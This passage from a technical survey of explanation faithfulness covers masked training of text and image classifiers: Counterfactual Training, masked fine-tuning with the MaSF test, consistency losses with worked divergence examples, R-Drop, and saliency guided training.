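The gain in robustness was much larger. They removed 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the tokens at random and measured accuracy on what was left. For BERT on SNLI, masked training raised that accuracy by as much as 22.9 points. Both kinds of model were tested with the same tokens missing, so missing information can't explain the difference.

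Masked training also made the choice of masking operation matter much less. Among ordinary models, blocking attention and inserting MASK tokens did best. Filling gaps with plausible words from a generative model was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best operation, although it is meant to produce realistic inputs. Hase and colleagues left that operation out of masked training because it required too much computation. The differences among the other four almost vanished, though blocking attention and zeroing embeddings still differed by 2.23 points when 80 per cent of the tokens were masked.

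The explanation scores mostly got worse. With random search, comprehensiveness fell on all six datasets, with the largest drop, 24.16 points, on BoolQ. Sufficiency worsened by 16.92 points on SNLI and changed much less on the other datasets. For SST-2, Hase and colleagues used reviews short enough to try every possible explanation, so a weak search isn't the cause there. The best sufficiency that any explanation could achieve worsened from −0.91 to 2.68, and the best comprehensiveness from 56.29 to 49.26.

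The scores for integrated gradients changed differently. On SNLI, its sufficiency improved from 43.76 to 32.91 and its comprehensiveness from 34.01 to 43.22. On the other four datasets with reported results, its sufficiency improved but its comprehensiveness fell. Its sufficiency on SNLI was still far worse than random search's 15.38. The gain has no obvious explanation, since the method's baseline was a row of MASK tokens, while these models were trained with blocked attention and their inputs contained no MASK tokens during that training.

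Hase and colleagues interpret the worse scores of masked-trained models as support for their argument against strange inputs. An ordinary model's output on masked text is erratic, so a search can more easily find a set of tokens that pushes the model's confidence close to 1 or 0. Such a set gets an excellent score without being a good explanation. They therefore recommend masked-trained models despite the lower scores, and caution against preferring ordinary models because they look easier to explain.

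Their interpretation fits the negative sufficiency scores of the ordinary models. But the comparison changes both the meaning of a masked input and the model itself. A network trained on masked inputs may also be better at predicting the answer from what remains after the features picked out by an explanation are removed, and that alone would lower comprehensiveness. Hase and colleagues left to future work the question of how much the random seed still affects explanations after masked training.

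### Masked fine-tuning

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, used a wider range of masks. Their method, masked fine-tuning, leaves half of each batch intact. For each example in the other half, it draws a masking rate between 0 and 100 per cent and replaces each token with MASK at that rate. Each batch includes both kinds of example because alternating between masked and unmasked batches can make training oscillate. The validation set contains a masked and an unmasked copy of every example.

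The network has to accept any mask, because the test of an attribution removes more and more tokens until none are left. Pretraining doesn't provide this, since models such as RoBERTa learn with only about 15 per cent of tokens masked. Ordinary fine-tuning may also undo what they learned about the MASK token.

Madsen and colleagues call the result a faithfulness measurable model, a term for any model designed to let us measure how faithful an explanation of it is. Such a model may not have a faithful explanation, whereas a model that is interpretable by design provides an explanation but not necessarily a way to check it.

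The experiments used two sizes of RoBERTa, with 125 and 355 million parameters, on 16 classification datasets with five random seeds each. Average accuracy on complete inputs did not fall, though the models needed roughly twice as many epochs. When all the training examples were masked instead of half, accuracy fell and training often failed to converge.

That average leaves out the runs that did not converge. Some runs of the larger model failed on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, two sets of artificial stories with questions, and in the worst case three of the five seeds failed. Madsen and colleagues suspect that the standard training settings are poorly suited to these artificial tasks. Their results for each dataset include the failed runs. Masked fine-tuning usually converged, and when it did, it did not reduce accuracy.

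Fully masked text provides a simple check on a classifier, because only the text's length remains visible. The classifier should do at least as well as always guessing the most common class. Models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than this baseline, while models fine-tuned on masked inputs reached it.

For partial masks there is no such baseline. A further worry is that an attribution doesn't mask at random, and a network trained on random masks may still find its masks strange. Madsen and colleagues therefore adapted MaSF, a statistical test that Matan and colleagues had developed for images. It looks for unusual activity inside the network:

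1. Run the network on the validation set, masked in the same way as the training data. For every layer and every coordinate of the hidden representation, record the largest value anywhere in the text.
2. Do the same for the text under test, and find where each value falls in the recorded distribution. A value near either end gets a small p-value, which means that values so extreme are rare.
3. Combine the p-values within each layer by Simes's method. Sort the N values from smallest to largest, multiply the i-th by N/i, and take the minimum. For example, 0.01, 0.04 and 0.30 give 0.03, 0.06 and 0.30, so the result is 0.03.
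4. Turn each layer's result into a new p-value by comparing it with results from the validation set, then combine the layers by Fisher's method, which adds up −2 log p.
5. Compare the total with totals from the validation set to get one p-value for the text, and use Simes's method again to get one for the whole test set.

The name abbreviates the order of operations (maximum, Simes, Fisher). Combining the p-values matters because a network has thousands of coordinates, and some will look unusual by chance.

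Madsen and colleagues ran the test separately on the masks from each attribution method. After masked fine-tuning, the masked texts consistently passed at the 5 per cent level, except on a few datasets, including bAbI-2, where they failed at 100 per cent masking. These failures probably occurred because the validation set contained very few fully masked texts for comparison. After ordinary fine-tuning, the masked texts often failed, though not on BoolQ, possibly because its training set was too small for the network to lose what it had learned about the MASK token.

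Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because an input is presumed familiar unless the test finds evidence against it. Madsen and colleagues say that no such test can prove familiarity. The test also doesn't measure how good the predictions are, so they pair it with accuracy. Earlier studies of explanations had mostly assumed that training on masked inputs solved the problem, and Madsen and colleagues tested that assumption.

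The faithfulness measure is Recursive ROAR without retraining. It uses the same scale, from 0 (no better than random masking) to 100 (performance drops immediately to the fully masked level). The table gives scores for the smaller RoBERTa model.

| Attribution | SST-2 | SST-2, Recursive ROAR | bAbI-2 | bAbI-2, Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 40.4 | 26.1 | 96.3 | 57.8 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute | 45.3 | 32.9 | 98.3 | 42.0 |
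| Integrated gradients, signed | 105.6 | – | 136.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, absolute | 54.9 | – | 96.3 | – |
| Leave-one-out, signed | 171.3 | – | 136.0 | – |
| Beam search | 187.3 | – | 139.2 | – |

An absolute attribution ranks tokens by the size of their effect, and a signed one ranks them by how strongly they favour the given class. Signed attributions can score above 100 because removing the words that favour "positive" leaves the words that favour "negative", so the network gives the wrong answer and does worse than it would with no words at all.

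Madsen and colleagues conclude that attributions based on masking are consistently the most faithful, as they expected for a network trained to handle masks. The evidence is less clear when signed methods are compared only with signed ones, and absolute with absolute. Signed leave-one-out easily beats signed integrated gradients on SST-2 but not on bAbI-2. Absolute leave-one-out scores lower than the plain gradient on the IMDB film reviews (39.8 against 47.8) and on hospital records about anaemia (49.2 against 62.1). Much of the advantage of masking seems to come from keeping the sign. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that comparing signed and absolute versions may be unfair, and they leave readers to judge.

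Beam search scores well for another reason. It searches for the order of masking tokens that does best on the faithfulness measure itself, keeping the ten most promising partial orders at each step. A high score is therefore not independent evidence that its explanations are faithful. The number of model runs grows with the square of the text's length, so beam search was too slow for the datasets with the longest texts. It also isn't guaranteed to find the best order, and on BoolQ it scored 261.4, compared with 323.1 for signed leave-one-out.

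The gradient scored higher under masked fine-tuning than under Recursive ROAR on all eight datasets for which both figures exist. Madsen and colleagues call the comparison imperfect because the two sets of scores differ in both the model and the measurement. The rise from 26.1 to 40.4 on SST-2, for example, could mean that the gradient describes the new network better, or that the label leak had lowered the Recursive ROAR score.

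They claim that masked fine-tuning makes attributions more faithful, but they admit that they lack the control that would settle this, which is to measure faithfulness on the same network with ordinary fine-tuning. They think no valid measurement is possible on that network because masked inputs would be out-of-distribution. Hase and colleagues did make this kind of comparison, using sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and took the difference as evidence about the scores. If masking doesn't give valid measurements on an ordinary network, then no masking test can show that masked training improved on it. Showing that would require other evidence about what the network uses.

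### What later work did with them

Both methods date from when BERT and RoBERTa were the usual text classifiers, and both require whoever trains the model to plan for explanations in advance. Later researchers have kept the idea of training on random masks but have often applied it elsewhere.

*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) returns to using a separate model for evaluation. It fine-tunes a copy of the classifier on randomly masked inputs, then uses that copy to compare attribution methods for text, images and time series. The copy needs fine-tuning only once for all the methods, and the random masks avoid ROAR's label leak.

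Their other change is to limit the test instead of preparing the network for every mask. If fine-tuning hides at most a share β of the input, so does grading, so the copy is never tested on a text with more missing than in fine-tuning. For example, if β is 10 per cent and an explanation selects 40 words of a 100-word text, grading hides at most 10 of those 40 at a time, chosen at random, and averages over many such draws.

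To test F-Fidelity, Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise to an attribution method's output, so they knew the correct ranking beforehand. F-Fidelity recovered that ranking better than earlier measures did. This shows that the score responds to added noise, but the original explanation might already have been unfaithful. The objection to EVAL-X also applies to F-Fidelity, because its scores describe the fine-tuned copy and not the classifier in use.

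A grader trained on random masks can also be fooled. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes two ways to do this to EVAL-X on film reviews. One builds "explanations" from words that are statistically associated with the label they are meant to convey. The other queries the grader to find any single word in the review that makes it output that label. An attacker without access to the grader can train several similar models on the same data and combine their votes. The EVAL-X scores did not reveal either method. The chosen words do predict the label, as the ideal solution p(y | x_S) requires, but neither the methods nor the grader checks whether the original classifier used them.

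For language models that generate text, *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) leaves the model unchanged instead of training it on masked inputs. A second model rewrites part of the text so that it still reads naturally. Different rewriting models gave consistent results, while simpler ways of replacing tokens did not. According to the paper, familiar inputs are especially important for off-the-shelf models that nobody has fine-tuned for the task. This approach suits users who can't retrain the model, but they have to trust the rewriting model.

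*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes training on masked inputs part of its definition of faithfulness. An attribution's scores must predict, within a stated tolerance, the effects of interventions on the model, such as masking. The model must also have been trained on such interventions or explicitly regularised for them, which for masking means that it saw masked contexts during training. Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning are ways to meet this training condition. A model that meets it can still have attributions that predict the effects of masking badly, and these would not count as faithful.

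## Loss terms that tie masked and unmasked predictions together

Counterfactual Training and masked fine-tuning both reward a network for giving a masked input its correct label. Neither compares that prediction with the network's own prediction on the complete input, although sufficiency and comprehensiveness are differences of exactly that kind. A consistency loss adds the comparison to training. For an input x with true label y and a masked copy x̃, the general form is

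loss = −log f_y(x) + λ × [ divergence between f(x) and f(x̃) ]

Here f(x) is the list of all class probabilities, and f_y(x) is the probability of class y. The first term is the task loss, the standard cross-entropy on the complete input. The second term is zero when the two predictions match and grows as they differ more. The weight λ, which the trainer picks in advance, sets how much a mismatch adds to the total loss.

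The consistency loss does not use labels. Suppose a network wrongly classifies a sarcastic review as positive. A label loss on a masked copy pushes the masked prediction towards "negative", the correct label, while a consistency loss pushes it towards "positive", the network's prediction on the complete review. This counts in favour of consistency losses, because an explanation is supposed to describe the network. But the network can also reduce the mismatch by changing its prediction on the complete input, which is the prediction to be explained.

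### Measuring the gap between two predictions

The usual measure is again the KL divergence. For two lists of class probabilities p and q,

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(c) log [ p(c) / q(c) ]

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. *Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) describes it informally as the information lost when q stands in for p. Since p does the weighting, the order matters. Take a network that outputs p = (0.9, 0.1) on a complete review and q = (0.6, 0.4) on a masked copy:

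D(p ‖ q) = 0.9 log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226

D(q ‖ p) = 0.6 log(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.311

Symmetrised KL is the average of the two, here 0.269. (Their sum, 0.538, goes by the name of Jeffreys divergence.) The Jensen–Shannon divergence is symmetric too, but it compares each prediction with the midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

JS(p, q) = ½ D(p ‖ m) + ½ D(q ‖ m)

The midpoint here is (0.75, 0.25), and the result is 0.063. The measures differ more when the masked prediction is far off, as in the last column below, where q is instead (0.001, 0.999).

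| Divergence, in nats | Masked prediction (0.6, 0.4) | Masked prediction (0.001, 0.999) |
|---|---|---|
| D(full ‖ masked) | 0.226 | 5.89 |
| D(masked ‖ full) | 0.311 | 2.29 |
| Average of the two | 0.269 | 4.09 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.063 | 0.52 |

The Jeffreys divergence has no upper limit and its sensitivity can cause numerical problems, while the Jensen–Shannon divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.693 (Nielsen, 2019, *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances*). When two predictions are close, Jensen–Shannon is about a quarter of either KL divergence. A value of λ tuned for one measure is therefore wrong for another, and no single factor converts between them when the predictions are far apart.

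Papers that appear to use the same loss can compute the divergence differently. *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training* (Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo, 2021) uses D(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)). *Exploring the Interplay of Interpretability and Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (Guesmi, Aswani and Shafique, 2024) puts the masked prediction first, and also swaps the arguments when it restates the earlier method's loss. *SCAAT* (Xu, Qin and colleagues, 2023), which uses perturbed inputs rather than masked ones, averages the two KLs and calls the result "Jensen–Shannon", a name that normally means the midpoint version. In the example, the two versions differ by a factor of more than four, and SCAAT's base-2 logarithms widen the gap by raising the average from 0.269 to 0.388. Anyone who reimplements SCAAT from the name alone, with the same λ, will train under a much weaker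 penalty.

### When the full prediction is fixed

The effect of a consistency loss is easiest to see when one of the two predictions is fixed. A trained classifier f, the teacher, is frozen, and a second network g learns to match f's predictions on the full input while seeing only the visible features. *FastSHAP* (2021) and *FW-Shapley* (2025) train surrogate models this way to estimate Shapley values.

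Fix the visible values v. Many complete inputs share them, and the teacher's output varies with the hidden features. Write f̄ for its average,

f̄ = E[ f(X) | the visible part of X is v ]

All these inputs look the same to g, so it must give them one common answer. Its average loss is

E[ D(f(X) ‖ g) ] = E[ Σ f_c(X) log f_c(X) ] − Σ f̄_c log g_c

where c runs over classes. The teacher's individual outputs have dropped out of the second sum, leaving only their average. Adding and subtracting Σ f̄_c log f̄_c gives

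E[ D(f(X) ‖ g) ] = E[ D(f(X) ‖ f̄) ] + D(f̄ ‖ g)

Only the last term depends on g, and it is zero exactly when g = f̄. The best masked prediction is therefore the average of the teacher's predictions over the values the hidden features could have taken, which is conditional sampling applied to the teacher. Covert and colleagues prove the same result for squared error and for a cross-entropy loss whose targets are the teacher's probabilities, which differs from KL only by a term that doesn't depend on g. As with a label loss, the masks must not depend on the input.

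For example, suppose two equally common reviews share the visible words "a superb cast", and the teacher gives "positive" 0.99 for one and 0.50 for the other. The best masked prediction is 0.745. Some loss remains even there, because one answer can't match both reviews:

E[ D(f(X) ‖ f̄) ] = H(f̄) − E[ H(f(X)) ] = 0.568 − 0.375 = 0.193

H is again the entropy. If a label Z is drawn at random from the teacher's probabilities, the first entropy is the uncertainty about Z given only the visible features, and the second is the average uncertainty given all the features. Their difference, the remaining loss, is thus the information that the hidden features carry about the teacher's prediction. It is zero if the hidden features never change the teacher's output. Covert and colleagues state that, up to a constant, a lower loss means that the visible features carry more information about Z, whether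 or not the teacher is good at its task.

Reversing the direction of the KL changes the best answer. The distribution that minimises the average of D(g ‖ f(X)) is the normalised geometric mean of the teacher's outputs, which Nielsen (2025) plots beside the arithmetic mean in *Curved representational Bregman divergences and their applications*. For the two reviews,

√(0.99 × 0.50) = 0.704 and √(0.01 × 0.50) = 0.071

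which rescale to 0.909 and 0.091. The teacher was almost certain that one review wasn't negative, and this direction charges g heavily for putting probability where any teacher output has almost none. Symmetrised KL lands in between, at about 0.84. The confident review then has a sufficiency of 0.99 − 0.745 = 0.245 under one direction and 0.08 under the other, with the same teacher and the same visible words. Forward KL, with the full prediction first, has the clearer interpretation for explanation, since its answer is an ordinary expected prediction.

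A label loss on masked inputs has a different target, the true frequency of each class given v. The two targets are the same if the teacher's probabilities are exactly right, but networks are often overconfident. Suppose the teacher gives a 0.95 probability of being positive to every review containing a certain phrase, but only 80 per cent of those reviews are positive. A masked predictor trained on labels will output 0.80 for the phrase alone, so sufficiency is 0.15 even though the hidden words had no influence on the teacher. A predictor trained to match the teacher outputs 0.95, which gives the correct sufficiency of zero.

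Training a model to match the teacher still doesn't show how the teacher computes its output. If the teacher is the network that ignores "masterpiece" in complete reviews, its average output over reviews containing the word is high, so the best masked prediction from that word alone is high too. Covert and colleagues suggest that people who want to know the model's mechanism may prefer methods based on interventions.

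### When one network makes both predictions

In most consistency training the same weights produce f(x) and f(x̃), and neither is fixed. The remaining loss is then no longer out of reach, because the network can lower it by making its full prediction depend less on whatever the mask hides. If the network is flexible enough to give the best masked prediction for every visible part, forward KL turns the objective into

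task loss + λ × [ information the hidden features carry about the prediction ]

averaged over masks. In other words, the consistency term puts a price on using features that might be missing.

A label loss on masked inputs lets the network be less confident when evidence is missing, without constraining its prediction on the complete input. For example, a network that is certain about a whole review and outputs 0.6 for a fragment of it may minimize the label losses on both. A consistency loss would penalize the difference between the two predictions for every such fragment.

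How much the penalty distorts the classifier depends on how the evidence is spread across the features. If two features are copies of each other and the mask hides one, the other still provides the same information, so the masked and unmasked predictions agree and the penalty is zero. The opposite extreme is exclusive-or (XOR). Let a and b each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently, and let the label be 1 when they differ and 0 when they match. The two inputs together determine the label, but either one alone gives no information about it.

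Suppose the mask always hides one of the two. By symmetry the best masked prediction is (½, ½). Let c be the network's confidence in the correct class on complete inputs. Its loss is

−log c + λ [ log 2 + c log c + (1 − c) log(1 − c) ]

where the bracket is D(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)). Setting the derivative to zero gives

λ c log [ c / (1 − c) ] = 1

and for λ = 1 the solution is c ≈ 0.78. Without the consistency term the best confidence would be 1. At that value the task loss is zero but the consistency term costs 0.693. At 0.78 the two terms cost 0.246 and 0.169, for a total of 0.415, so the network does better by being less sure of answers it knows.

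Accuracy stays at 100 per cent for any finite λ, because the equation has no solution at or below one half, so the correct class always has the higher probability. But the confidence falls to about 0.58 at λ = 5. It also depends on the divergence used. At λ = 1, the best confidence is 0.75 with the reversed KL, 0.76 with symmetrised KL and 0.96 with Jensen–Shannon. A label loss on the masked inputs would have left the confidence at 1.

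The consistency loss improves the sufficiency score, where lower is better, without lowering accuracy. Keeping a single feature used to lower the confidence from 1 to 0.5, a sufficiency of 0.50, and now lowers it from 0.78 to 0.5, a sufficiency of 0.28. But that feature is as useless on its own as before, and the network still needs both features. The score improved because the network became less confident on the full input.

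Real data are rarely as extreme as XOR, but parts of language come close. In "did not enjoy", the word "not" reverses the meaning of "enjoy", and a network that sees only one of the two words may reach the wrong conclusion. A consistency loss penalises confident predictions that rely on such combinations, and favours redundant evidence, where several parts of the input each support the same conclusion. If the data contain plenty of redundant evidence, the network may be able to switch to it without losing much confidence, but otherwise it has to become less confident, as with XOR.

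The calculation assumes the network can set its masked and full predictions separately. A real network uses the same weights for both and can't always do that, so 0.78 is the ideal solution for this objective, and a particular training run may give a different value.

### Constant predictions and stopped gradients

A network that gives the same output for every input has a consistency loss of zero under every mask, so the consistency term alone is not enough to distinguish it from a good network. A constant network is also the easiest solution to find, but the task loss rules it out. The best constant prediction is the overall class frequencies, which gives a loss of 0.693 in the XOR case, compared with 0.415 for the optimum.

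A larger λ can't make the constant prediction exactly optimal again here, though it can bring the optimum close to it. Raising the confidence from c = ½ by a small amount d lowers the task loss by about 2d and raises the consistency loss by only about 2λd². Whatever the value of λ, the decrease is larger than the increase when d is small enough, so the total loss falls.

The gradients show how the full prediction gets dragged down. Before producing probabilities, a classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit. Take the earlier example, with (0.9, 0.1) on the complete input, (0.6, 0.4) on the masked one, the first class correct, and λ = 1. Three gradients act on the first class's logits:

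- On the complete input, the task loss contributes 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. Training moves against the gradient, so this raises the logit.
- On the complete input, the consistency loss contributes 0.9 × [ log(0.9/0.6) − 0.226 ] = 0.16, which lowers it.
- On the masked input, the consistency loss contributes 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, which raises that logit.

The two predictions move towards each other. On the complete input, the downward push is stronger, so this example makes the network less confident in a correct answer.

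Stopping the gradient through the unmasked branch removes the second item. The training code treats f(x) as a constant when it differentiates the consistency term, so only the masked prediction moves to close the gap. The network in effect becomes its own teacher, so the result for a fixed teacher applies at each step, and the masked prediction moves toward the average of the current full predictions. In the XOR case, the full confidence now goes to 1 while the masked prediction stays at one half. The consistency term stays at 0.693, the largest value it can have when the masked prediction is one half. The term's value at the end of training measures how much the prediction depends on features that the mask hides, so a high value is not a sign that training failed.

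Even with a stopped gradient, training on masked inputs can still change the unmasked prediction, because the network uses the same weights for both. Only taking the unmasked prediction from a frozen teacher, whose weights are never updated, prevents this completely.

Someone who wants to measure how an existing classifier depends on its features has good reason to stop the gradient through the full prediction, or to freeze the classifier. Someone who wants a classifier that depends on fewer features should let the gradient through, because the pressure on the full prediction reduces that dependence. The algorithm that Ismail and colleagues print differentiates the whole loss and shows no stopped gradient, so a change in the explanations after training may partly reflect a change in the classifier.

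A third possibility is to freeze the classifier and let the mask move. In *VISION DIFFMASK* (2023), Nalmpantis, Panagiotopoulos and colleagues do this for a vision transformer. They train a small added network to keep as few image patches as possible, subject to

D(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)) ≤ m

and they start with a margin m of 0.1. For a classifier that outputs (0.9, 0.1) on the complete image, that margin lets the confidence fall to about 0.72, with natural logarithms. The formula for the divergence is the one Ismail and colleagues use, but here a small value can't come from a change in the classifier. It can still come from an odd response to masked patches. Nalmpantis and colleagues found that the transformer treats black patches as information, so they fill the gaps with a learned vector instead.

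### The same idea applied to dropout

Consistency losses also have a life outside explanation, and a well-known one shows by contrast what is peculiar about masking. Dropout is a standard training technique that switches off a random selection of a network's internal units at each step. It makes overfitting less likely, but it means that training uses thinned-out versions of the network while deployment uses the whole. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *R-Drop*, reduce this mismatch by running each input through the network twice, with different units switched off. If p₁ and p₂ are the two predictions, the loss is

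−log p₁(y) − log p₂(y) + (α/2) [ D(p₁ ‖ p₂) + D(p₂ ‖ p₁) ]

where α plays the part of λ. The two passes have equal standing, so a symmetric divergence is the natural choice, and gradients flow through both. Liang and colleagues contrast this with ELD, an earlier method that compares a thinned network with the whole one and sends gradients only through the thinned one. They regard that as less efficient. ELD also compares hidden representations by squared distance, where R-Drop compares the output probabilities.

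R-Drop improved scores on a wide range of tasks. On the GLUE language tasks, BERT's average score rose from 82.85 to 84.06 and that of a large RoBERTa from 88.93 to 89.73. A vision transformer's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 83.97 to 84.38 per cent. The weight on the extra loss term, α, needed tuning. For German-to-English translation, the BLEU score (overlap with reference translations) was 34.64 without the extra term, 36.05 with α = 1, 37.25 with α = 5 and 36.95 with α = 10. For language understanding, α was chosen from 0.1, 0.5 and 1.

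These gains don't carry over to masked inputs as easily as the formulas suggest. In R-Drop both passes normally have the whole input to work from, so the correct probabilities are the same for both. A perfect classifier would have no disagreement between them, and the task loss and the consistency term have the same ideal solution. When a mask hides decisive evidence, the correct probabilities for the two versions differ, and a perfect classifier ought to disagree with itself. The consistency term then penalises it for being right. (The line isn't sharp, since dropout can also act on the input layer. Liang and colleagues mention a closer relative, Cutoff, which erases part of a sentence and penalises the difference from the prediction on the original.)

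R-Drop gave its best translations with α = 5. Because it has two task terms, this corresponds to λ = 2.5 in an objective with one. In the XOR case, however, symmetrised KL with λ = 2.5 would reduce the best confidence on complete inputs from 1 to about 0.65.

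## Masking the features the model relies on least

A consistency loss distorts a classifier when the mask hides evidence the classifier needs, as in the XOR case. It does no harm when the mask hides only irrelevant features. Ismail and colleagues therefore don't mask at random. Their method, saliency guided training, masks the features to which the network is currently least sensitive and penalises any change in its prediction. (Saliency is another word for attribution, used mostly for images.)

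Masking the features a model relies on least is meant to produce cleaner gradients. Attribution maps made from gradients are often speckled, with high scores scattered over the background. Ismail and colleagues reason that if gradients explain a network faithfully, irrelevant features should have gradients close to zero, and they train the network until this is the case.

### The algorithm

Each training step works as follows:

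1. For every example in the batch, compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to each input feature.
2. Rank the features by gradient and pick the lowest k per cent.
3. Make a copy of the example with those features replaced.
4. Run the network on both versions. The loss is the cross-entropy on the original plus λ × D(f(x) ‖ f(x̃)), where x̃ is the masked copy.
5. Update the weights.

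The ranking changes as the network learns, because every step computes new gradients.

In images and time series, Ismail and colleagues replace each masked value with a random value from the feature's normal range. In text, they replace each masked word with the nearest earlier word that has a high gradient, so "a superb and quite moving film" might become "superb superb superb superb moving moving". They also tried deleting the masked words, or replacing them with an unknown-word token, a separator token or random words. Repeating the high-gradient word worked best across their three text datasets.

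They used λ = 1 throughout and set k to 50 per cent for images and 60 to 80 per cent for text. For time series, k ranged from 2 to 90 per cent, depending on the dataset and the network. The method needs twice the memory of standard training. On CIFAR-10, it also took 3.3 times as long, with 124 epochs of about 75 seconds instead of 118 epochs of about 24 seconds.

The published formula ranks features by their signed gradients. Read literally, it masks features with large negative gradients first, although the same paper treats those features as informative. Some later versions rank by absolute value instead.

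### Results on images, text and time series

On images, accuracy hardly changed, going from 99.4 to 99.3 per cent on MNIST (handwritten digits), from 92.0 to 91.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 96.6 to 96.9 on photographs of 260 bird species. The gradient maps looked cleaner on all three, but Ismail and colleagues measured the explanations only on MNIST, because it is the only one with a background known to be uninformative. They used a deletion curve that plots accuracy instead of class probability, and replaced the removed pixels with black. Saliency guided training reduced the area under this curve from 3,360 to 1,818 (smaller is better).

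For text they used a recurrent network and three datasets from the ERASER benchmark. These are the results for integrated gradients:

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary → guided | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Random ranking: comprehensiveness, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 88.90 → 89.80 | 0.265 → 0.306 | 0.054 → 0.002 | 0.056, 0.294 |
| FEVER | 72.34 → 72.55 | 0.008 → 0.009 | 0.005 → 0.004 | 0.001, 0.003 |
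| e-SNLI | 90.26 → 90.68 | 0.099 → 0.104 | 0.461 → 0.419 | 0.058, 0.366 |

On the film reviews, guided training clearly improved both scores. On the other two datasets, a random ranking had better sufficiency than every gradient method, with or without guided training. Ismail and colleagues suggest this is because the selected words make up a very short text. Training doesn't prepare the network for such texts, since the masked copies keep their full length and repeat the important words.

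The time series are synthetic, so the cells that determine the class are known. Each example is a grid of 50 time steps by 50 features. The generator adds 1 to the cells in one block for the positive class and subtracts 1 for the negative class. Precision is the share of highly ranked cells that lie in the block, and recall is the share of the block's cells that are highly ranked. The table gives precision minus the precision of a random ranking, averaged over ten datasets. Test accuracy was 99 or 100 per cent throughout.

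| Network | Gradient, ordinary → guided | Integrated gradients, ordinary → guided |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM (a recurrent network) | −0.113 → −0.119 | −0.083 → −0.024 |
| LSTM with input-cell attention | 0.060 → 0.118 | 0.188 → 0.245 |
| Temporal convolutional network | 0.106 → 0.168 | 0.233 → 0.291 |
| Transformer | −0.054 → −0.062 | 0.061 → 0.044 |

The two middle networks improved. The plain LSTM remained worse than random, although in a separate test guided training removed its tendency to overlook informative features at early time steps. For the transformer, precision fell for five of the six attribution methods tested, and recall fell for four. Some large failures also don't show up in the averages. On one dataset, where the block's position in time determined the class, the convolutional network's precision fell from 0.233 to 0.069 with DeepLIFT, a method that compares each unit's activity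 with a reference value. For this dataset, guided training masked 70 per cent of the cells.

### The circularity objection

At the start of training the weights are random, so the first gradients carry little information about which features matter. The method still masks the features that rank lowest and trains the network to ignore them. This keeps their gradients low, so they are likely to be masked again, and a feature may end up irrelevant to the network because it once ranked low.

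For example, suppose two sensors always give the same reading, +1 or −1, which matches the label nine times in ten. A classifier computes the logit w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, so ranking the sensors by gradient is the same as ranking them by weight. The weights start at 0.6 and 0.4.

The readings are identical, so ordinary training affects only the sum of the weights. The best sum is log 9, about 2.2. Training raises both weights by the same amount, to 1.2 and 1.0.

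Saliency guided training replaces the second reading with a random one, which contradicts the first reading half the time. The consistency loss is zero only if w₂ is zero. Since the second sensor adds no information, the classifier can move all its weight to the first without predicting any worse, and the weights end at 2.2 and 0. If they had started at 0.4 and 0.6, they would have ended at 0 and 2.2.

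All these classifiers make the same predictions on real data. The attribution that assigns all the importance to the first sensor is faithful, because the final classifier does ignore the second. But the first sensor is not more informative than the second. The classifier's starting weights determined which sensor it came to rely on. With random masking that hides each sensor equally often, the consistency loss favours equal weights instead.

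The method removes noise when the low-ranked features are irrelevant. For example, some corner pixels are black in every MNIST digit. If a network has a separate first-layer weight for each pixel, ordinary training never adjusts the weights for those corner pixels, because their input is always zero. The weights keep their random starting values, which appear as speckle in the gradient map. Training with random values in those pixels shrinks the weights without reducing accuracy.

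A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere, such as a hospital's marker in the corner of an X-ray. If the network learns the marker before it learns what the lungs look like, the marker has a high gradient and is never masked. The lungs have low gradients, so they are masked, and the consistency loss reduces the network's use of them. The task loss counteracts this if the lungs carry information that the marker lacks, so the risk is greatest when the marker is almost enough to predict the label by itself. *Saliency Guided Adversarial Training for Learning Generalizable Features* (2022) acknowledges that images masked in this way still contain some shortcut features, and adds adversarial training to remove them.

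It is unknown how often early rankings decide which features a network ends up relying on. Ismail and colleagues average over five runs without comparing the features each run came to rely on. In one experiment, they trained a network on MNIST in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned it with saliency guided training, so the first rankings came from a network that had already learned the task. The area under the accuracy curve was 2,259, compared with 3,360 for ordinary training and 1,818 for guided training from scratch. Starting from a trained network reduces the influence of the random starting weights, but any shortcut that network had learned would still rank high.

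### Adaptive and adversarial versions

The share of irrelevant pixels differs from image to image, so a fixed k masks too much of some images and too little of others. *SMOOT* (Karkehabadi, Homayoun and Sasan, 2024) adjusts k for each image during training. It starts by masking 50 per cent of every image. If masking raises the network's confidence in its leading classes, the masked share increases for the next epoch. Otherwise it decreases. The share always stays between 20 and 80 per cent.

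One of their preliminary results is relevant to the circularity objection. They masked CIFAR-10 images starting with the pixels with the highest gradients, expecting performance to fall steadily, but for 16 per cent of test images it rose at first. A high gradient means only that the output is sensitive to a pixel. That pixel may be pulling the output towards the wrong class, and saliency guided training would still always keep it.

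SCAAT, the method of Xu and colleagues, applies adversarial perturbations (small changes chosen to alter the output as much as possible) only to low-gradient pixels, and trains the network to give the same prediction anyway. It raises the share of perturbed pixels when the network still classifies the altered image correctly and lowers it when it doesn't. Training takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, or 1.4 times with a faster search for perturbations.

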